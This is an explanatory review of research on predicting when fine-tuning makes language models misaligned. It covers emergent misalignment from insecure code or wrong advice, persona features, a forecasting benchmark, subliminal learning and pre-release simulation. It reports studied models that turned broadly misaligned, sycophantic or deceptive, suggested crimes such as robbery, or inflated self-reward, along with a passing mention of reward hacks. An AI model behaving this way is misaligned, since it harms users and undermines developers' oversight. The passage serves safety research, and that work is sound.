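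Training runs sometimes agree well, as when agents related to the coin agent learned the same wrong goals across seeds. But reinforcement learning can magnify small differences, since a behaviour that happens to succeed early becomes more common, which gives it more chances to succeed. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the research group Geodesic, calls this "rich-get-richer" and uses it to argue for paying more attention to the state of a model before reinforcement learning begins.

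In an old puzzle from probability theory, an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles near a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A player who knows the rule and the starting point exactly still can't predict whether the urn will end up mostly red.

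*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes something similar in a small language model. The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself, and chose its own reward from 0 to 9 after each answer. Zhong ran this 60 times, with one wording of the reward request in half the runs and a different wording in the other half. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. Some of the trained models claimed human-like feelings, one became a party loyalist, and another filled its answers with praise for their quality. The model always identified itself correctly as Qwen before training, but afterwards its identities ranged from Llama-3 to the "Guardian Angel of China".

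Zhong calls this a toy project, and it is close to a worst case, because when a model sets its own reward, nothing outside the model corrects an early accident. Ordinary training has a fixed task, but rare discoveries can still make runs diverge. If a model tries a particular hack once in 10,000 replies on average, a run with 12,800 replies has about a 28% chance of never trying it. Two otherwise identical runs could then differ in whether the hack becomes a habit. Zhong was able to do 60 runs with a two-billion-parameter model, but a developer training a frontier model will usually see only one.

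## Forecasts of misaligned behaviour made before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a finished language model on about a thousand examples costs little compared with training one from scratch. Researchers can therefore repeat it hundreds of times and compare their forecasts with the results, which nobody can do for a frontier training run. Much of this work responds to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly flawed data leads to bad behaviour well beyond the subject of that data.

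### A result that experts did not foresee

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, whereas the original GPT-4o almost never did. The misalignment disappeared when the training requests explained that the user needed insecure code for a computer security class, even though the code contained the same flaws. Experts surveyed before publication found the result highly unexpected.

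Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to questions about health, law, car maintenance, maths and several other subjects. Every set of wrong answers had this effect, and the matching sets of correct answers did not. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The effect also appeared in models without safety training, and in a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers.

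Anyone who had seen these results could forecast that the effects of training on the next set of wrong answers would spread too. It would be more useful to predict how far a given dataset's effects will spread, and to which behaviours. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the reason narrow data generalise so broadly is still contested, and the two best-known explanations help only partly with this prediction.

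### Why the broad solution might win

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues attribute the effect to inductive bias. A model can fit a set of bad medical advice by becoming harmful in general or only on medical questions. The researchers could produce the narrow version only by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers in other areas. The broad solution was more efficient, meaning it fitted the data better for a given size of weight change. It was also more stable, meaning small random changes to the weights damaged it less.

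A toy calculation shows how a narrow solution can cost more. Suppose the solvent supplier fine-tunes a chatbot on dangerous storage advice. The chatbot already has a feature for "give harmful advice", with strength $s$ on every prompt, and a feature for solvents, with strength $d$ on solvent prompts and 0 elsewhere. Training has to raise the harmfulness of solvent answers by 1. The smallest change to the weights that achieves this also raises the harmfulness of all other answers by

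$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+d^2}.$$

With $s=3$ and $d=1$, the rise on other prompts is 0.9. A solution that used only the solvent feature would cause no rise on other prompts, but its squared weight change would be ten times as large. With $s=1$ and $d=3$, the rise on other prompts would be 0.1.

Other experiments fit this explanation. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the advice equally well with less broad misalignment. They found none that was meaningfully better. In most settings, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell.

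The explanation implies that the effects of harmful data will usually spread, but it does not predict by how much. The amount depends on the strengths of features inside the pretrained model, such as $s$ and $d$. Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency and stability on solutions they had already trained.

### The persona account

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens a malicious character because that character makes the wrong answers more likely. The model would then also show the character's other behaviours.

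They looked for these characters with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They ranked its 2.1 million features by how much their activity rose after fine-tuning and tested the top 1,000 by strengthening each one in the original GPT-4o. Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful, a "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pretraining data, and several others were related to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

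The toxic persona feature also separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones perfectly. When Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues mixed good and bad data, misaligned answers appeared once about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was noticeably more active at 5% bad data, when the usual test still found no misaligned answers. But this increase can be measured only after fine-tuning, so the method detects misalignment early but does not forecast it from the data.

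The persona account suggests an informal forecast that fine-tuning data will cause broad misalignment if a malicious character would plausibly have written it. This would explain why insecure code for a security class is harmless. The forecast works less well for a dataset in which the assistant professes unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, because training on it also causes emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found some broad misalignment after training on the most upvoted answers from an online chemistry forum, although the most downvoted answers caused more. They suggest that fine-tuning may partly overwrite earlier safety training, in which case some of the misalignment has little to do with the content of the new data.

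### Which prompts change the most

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, forecast misaligned behaviour prompt by prompt. Before fine-tuning, they ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its internal activations. They then measured how far each test prompt's activations were from that average. After fine-tuning, another language model scored the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were.

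The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and dataset and used 822 test prompts from a public collection of chats. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers. The average rank correlation between distance and score was $-0.73$, where $-1$ would be a perfect inverse ranking. It was $-0.07$ in the models before fine-tuning, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning.

This method comes closer to an error map than any other in this area. The training data cause the error here, so the error shrinks with distance from the data, as we would expect from the pretrained kernel. A common baseline assumes the opposite, that errors grow with distance from the data.

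The correlation overstates how well the method would do on a single prompt, because Li, Dai and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances. They also reported results from the best-performing layer of each network, though many other layers gave similar results. For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so part of the pattern may reflect how much freedom a prompt gives the model to say something evil.

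The results challenge both explanations of emergent misalignment. When Li, Dai and colleagues changed the format of training data but not its content, for example by turning medical advice into Python functions, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested an earlier claim that models misaligned by different datasets share one internal direction of misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction cut misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a copy trained on insecure code raised them to 15.3%.

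They also argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to an evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the answers were evil at all distances, with an average correlation of $-0.08$. This is good evidence against a complete switch of character, but the pattern seen after fine-tuning could also come from a persona that nearby prompts evoke more strongly than distant ones.

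Distance was no longer a useful predictor for small changes of wording. Adding a random token to the end of a question could change the evil score a lot, but distance barely predicted by how much (correlations between $-0.06$ and $-0.12$). A direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, but fitting it requires the fine-tuned model. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues report that activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in harmlessness scores between questions, once a statistical model had learned the relation from scores measured after fine-tuning.

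### Forecasts from reading the data

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen et al.) introduces a benchmark of over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning will make a given kind of misbehaviour more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and excessive refusal.

Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 examples of one failure in one subject, such as sycophantic business advice. The researchers kept only examples that a GPT-5 monitor did not flag as unsafe, so the flaws are not blatant. Six datasets contain checked, harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two public collections of training data, and most have flawed examples mixed in at 10%, 25% or 50%.

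To measure each failure mode, Chen and colleagues asked the model 200 multiple-choice questions, 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. They count a failure as having emerged only if its increase is statistically significant across the 200 questions and larger than harmless fine-tuning would produce in the same model. To set that threshold, they fine-tuned each model on the six harmless datasets and took the average increase plus a multiple of the standard deviation. If harmless data raised a model's sycophancy by 0.5 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 and a multiplier of 3, a new dataset would have to raise it by more than 1.7 points.

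Their forecaster combines four signals, all available before anyone fine-tunes the target model on the new data:

- $\alpha$, how often this failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs with other models and datasets
- $\gamma$, how coherently the new data push towards this failure mode
- $B$, the highest such score for any of the failure modes
- $b$, how often the target model already picks the misaligned answer.

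To get $\gamma$ and $B$, a GPT-5 agent samples 100 to 200 examples from the dataset and writes a short report on any bad patterns and how common they are. For the dataset of sycophantic business advice, the agent reported that nearly every answer endorsed the user's premise, and that the assistant would support opposite positions depending on how the user phrased the question. A second language model reads the report and some of the examples, then scores the data from 0 to 100 for each failure mode.

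A logistic regression turns the signals into a probability $p$. With each signal measured in standard deviations from its average, the fitted formula is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-1.97+0.96\,\alpha-0.50\,\gamma+2.40\,B-0.19\,b.$$

If all the signals are average, the forecast is 12%. For a dataset whose $\gamma$ and $B$ are both one standard deviation above average, the forecast is 71% if the failure mode emerges unusually often ($\alpha=1$) and 26% if it is unusually rare ($\alpha=-1$).

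Because $\gamma$ and $B$ are almost perfectly correlated, the regression can't separate their effects. The negative weight on $\gamma$ is therefore an artefact, not evidence that data aimed at a failure make that failure less likely. Dropping $\gamma$ leaves the forecasts as good as before.

### How well the forecasts did

Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on the five most capable models and nine datasets, none of which it had seen. It got an AUROC of 0.801, against 0.5 for guessing, and a Brier score of 0.134, against about 0.17 for always forecasting the average.

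| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Four signals, combined by logistic regression | 0.801 |
| The same four signals, given to GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.785 |
| Frontier models shown how weaker models turned out on the same data | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| How often the failure mode usually emerges ($\alpha$ alone) | 0.713 |
| An open model fine-tuned to make these forecasts | 0.682 |
| Frontier models prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
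| The target model forecasting its own behaviour | 0.448 |

Given the same signals as the regression, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well, but its probabilities were much less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.206. The target models forecast their own behaviour poorly, but they were weaker than the other forecasters and may just have been worse at forecasting, so the result doesn't show that models lack insight into themselves.

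$\alpha$ alone performs strongly compared with methods that read the data, but it gives every dataset the same number, so it can't help a developer choose between datasets. When Chen and colleagues calculated AUROC separately within each failure mode, $\alpha$ alone scored exactly 0.5 and the full forecaster scored 0.79. Within a single dataset, however, reading the data added nothing. The forecaster in effect estimates how hazardous a dataset is, adjusts for how common the failure mode is, and makes only a small correction for the model.

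Up to 40% of the variation in outcomes across the training runs came from how particular models responded to particular datasets, though this figure includes noise in the labels. A forecaster that accounted for a model's inductive bias could in principle predict some of this variation.

Chen and colleagues report an interval of 0.774 to 0.827 for the forecaster's AUROC, which is probably too narrow because they calculated it as if the 426 test cases were independent. Those cases come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of the same collection, UltraChat. When the team split the models and datasets at random 200 times, the AUROC mostly fell between 0.71 and 0.90, with a median of 0.82. The forecaster is clearly better than chance, but its margin over the other methods could change on new data.

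The forecaster relies mainly on a language model's judgement of what the data mean and on a pattern the regression learned from earlier runs: data that push hard towards one kind of misbehaviour usually bring out others. The strongest score $B$ had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged. This pattern is, in a sense, knowledge about inductive bias, but nobody derived it from a theory of training. None of the four signals measures smoothness, frequency or any other mathematical kind of simplicity.

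The forecasts still specify only kinds of misbehaviour, not the inputs on which it would occur. The outcomes are changes in multiple-choice answers, so some are tiny. Excluding the harmless datasets, the rate of misaligned answers shifted by less than one percentage point in 15% of the cases where misbehaviour was counted as having emerged.

### Cleaning the data with a forecast

If a forecast is right about why a dataset is dangerous, removing the examples it identifies as harmful should make the dataset safer. Chen and colleagues first tried this on a mixture of harmless answers, sycophantic business advice and coding help in which the assistant deliberately underperformed. They used a language model to find the bad examples. It caught 2% of the deliberately poor coding answers on its own and 21% when it could also read the forecast and its reasoning, so most of them stayed in the data.

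They then cleaned 1,000 ordinary UltraChat conversations, keeping 756. Models fine-tuned on the cleaned data showed less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than models fine-tuned on all of it. But a fair test also has to compare the cleaned data with a random selection of the same size. The table shows how many percentage points of misalignment fine-tuning added, averaged over 15 failure modes:

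| Model | All 1,000 conversations | 756 chosen by forecast | 756 chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

For GPT-4.1, deleting conversations at random worked better than using the forecast to choose which ones to delete. For Qwen3.5-4B, random deletion doubled the misalignment. This is hard to explain except as noise between runs, so the forecast's apparent benefit could partly be noise too. The benefit was clearer when the researchers mixed in 10% sycophantic advice. Cleaning then reduced the added misalignment by 26% on one model and 59% on another.

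Filtering the training data had no clear benefit in open conversation. An automated auditor held 1,500 conversations of up to 30 turns with each fine-tuned copy of GPT-4.1, and a judge rated how concerning the behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average was 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after training on the filtered data, too small a difference to distinguish from zero. Ordinary chat data may contain little for the filter to remove.

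### Forecasts from inside the model

Reading the training data can't reveal a danger that isn't visible in their content. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference, such as a liking for pandas, from data that never mention it and look harmless to both people and language models. Researchers have produced this effect even with lists of numbers.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to predict such effects by simulating the training. They run the original model on the new dataset and average its activations at the last token of each example. While the model answers a test question, they add this average $h$ to its activations $a$ at every layer:

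$$\tilde a=a+c\,h.$$

The number $c$ sets the strength of the push. If the altered model mentions pandas more often when asked for its favourite animal, fine-tuning is predicted to have the same effect. Making this prediction for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the fine-tuning.

They tested the method on four datasets, each meant to instil one preference without mentioning it. For Qwen3-14B, the rates at which the model named the preferred item were:

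| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The panda and UK predictions are impressive, given that GPT-4o and a keyword search found nothing suspicious in the data. The Reagan prediction had the right direction but badly wrong size, and the New York prediction had the wrong direction. The predictions are not fully blind, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried values of $c$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, and they didn't describe how to choose $c$ without knowing the answer.

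The safety results were weaker. Two instruction-following datasets and two code datasets all made the model somewhat less safe, and the method correctly predicted the drop in safety for each. But it ranked both instruction datasets as more dangerous than both code datasets, when the code datasets were actually more dangerous.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied preference data, in which each prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected reply. Training on such pairs should strengthen whatever distinguishes the preferred replies, whether or not the developers intended it. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of related features in the replies, and forecast the effect of training from the difference in each group's activity between the preferred and rejected replies.

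In a test that trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, a widely used open dataset, the forecasts explained 90% of the variation across feature groups in how much the model's replies changed. Forecasts about particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%, partly because some of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The method also led Bhalla and colleagues to predict that training on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards, because in some of its examples the preferred reply complied with an unsafe request. The trained model did score worse on a safety test. Other, odder predictions also came true, such as more agreement with users' speculative physics and more web links in replies on sensitive topics.

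These are the most accurate forecasts in this group, but emergent misalignment is harder to predict because it involves behaviour that is absent from the model's training data. Bhalla and colleagues measured the feature changes on prompts from the same dataset, so the 90% reflects how well a model learns patterns in that data.

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tested spread directly. They trained four base models to follow one value at a time and measured how this affected their support for 66 values drawn from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how its models should behave. If a model supported a value in a share $a$ of the test situations before training and $a'$ afterwards, the effect is

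$$G=\frac{a'-a}{1-a}\ \text{ for a rise,}\qquad G=\frac{a'-a}{a}\ \text{ for a fall.}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives 0.5, because it closes half the remaining gap, and a fall from 60% to 30% gives $-0.5$.

Liu and colleagues then asked whether training on one value has a larger effect on similar values. Similarity judged from short written descriptions of the values had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the measured effects. The best methods based on the model's activations, using example replies that supported or opposed each value, reached 0.45. No symmetric measure of similarity could have scored above about 0.89, because training on honesty may affect kindness differently than training on kindness affects honesty.

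Chen and colleagues did forecast successfully from text, but their auditor reads a hundred or more training examples, not a one-line description. Liu and colleagues also found that comparing texts worked much better with examples of behaviour than with descriptions, though still not as well as comparing activations. A developer who plans to train a model to be more empathetic would learn little about the side effects from the word "empathetic" alone.

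The pattern of similarities between values was similar across different base models and training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. If that holds for larger models, a developer could estimate side effects on a small open model before training an expensive one. No one has yet tested the three activation-based methods and the data-reading forecaster on the same questions, so it isn't clear how much each would add to the others.

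### Later training and the last check before release

A forecast that is correct for one dataset can become wrong if developers train the model further. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with just 35 steps of training on good answers, even when those answers were about health. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found very fast recovery at first, but traced most of it to a difference in the length of the training replies. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A forecaster who looks only at the meaning of the data would overlook a cause like reply length.

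Training with no obvious connection to safety can also affect misalignment. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example by having it generate several replies and training it on the one it is most confident in. In models with deliberately planted flaws, this usually reduced emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. They suggest that consistency training removes unstable habits and reinforces stable ones.

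Africa and Mani also derived a test that developers could run before fine-tuning. A method that keeps the highest-scoring of several replies will increase misalignment if higher-scoring replies tend to be more misaligned, and reduce it if they tend to be less misaligned. The proof is sound, but in most of their experiments misalignment changed even though the scores had little relation to it. They think the main cause was the shift produced by training on the model's own replies, which the test doesn't measure.

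Some failures become clear only in the finished model. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built one tool that searches a model for unintended behaviours and another that traces them to particular training data. In models including Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1, they found behaviours such as rejecting a true fact because of the format of the question. They attribute many of these failures to the way developers assemble training data from separate chunks, each with its own incidental patterns. If most of the questions in one format come from a chunk that teaches the model to correct false claims, the model can learn to treat that format as a cue to disagree. Developers could look for such imbalances before training, but they would first have to think of the pattern to check for.

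Developers can also wait until training is over to forecast how a model will behave in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had the new model respond in simulated conversations based on real ones and counted how often it misbehaved. These estimates helped predict the rates after release, and were better than estimates from conversations that researchers had chosen for their difficulty. The new model was also about as likely to suspect a test in these simulations as in real use, which is not true of traditional safety tests. Public chat data worked as a starting point too, so outside researchers could make such forecasts without a company's private records.

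Testing a model after training requires no theory of inductive bias, because developers can observe the model's behaviour directly. By then, however, they have already paid for the training, and if the result is bad, they have to repair the model.
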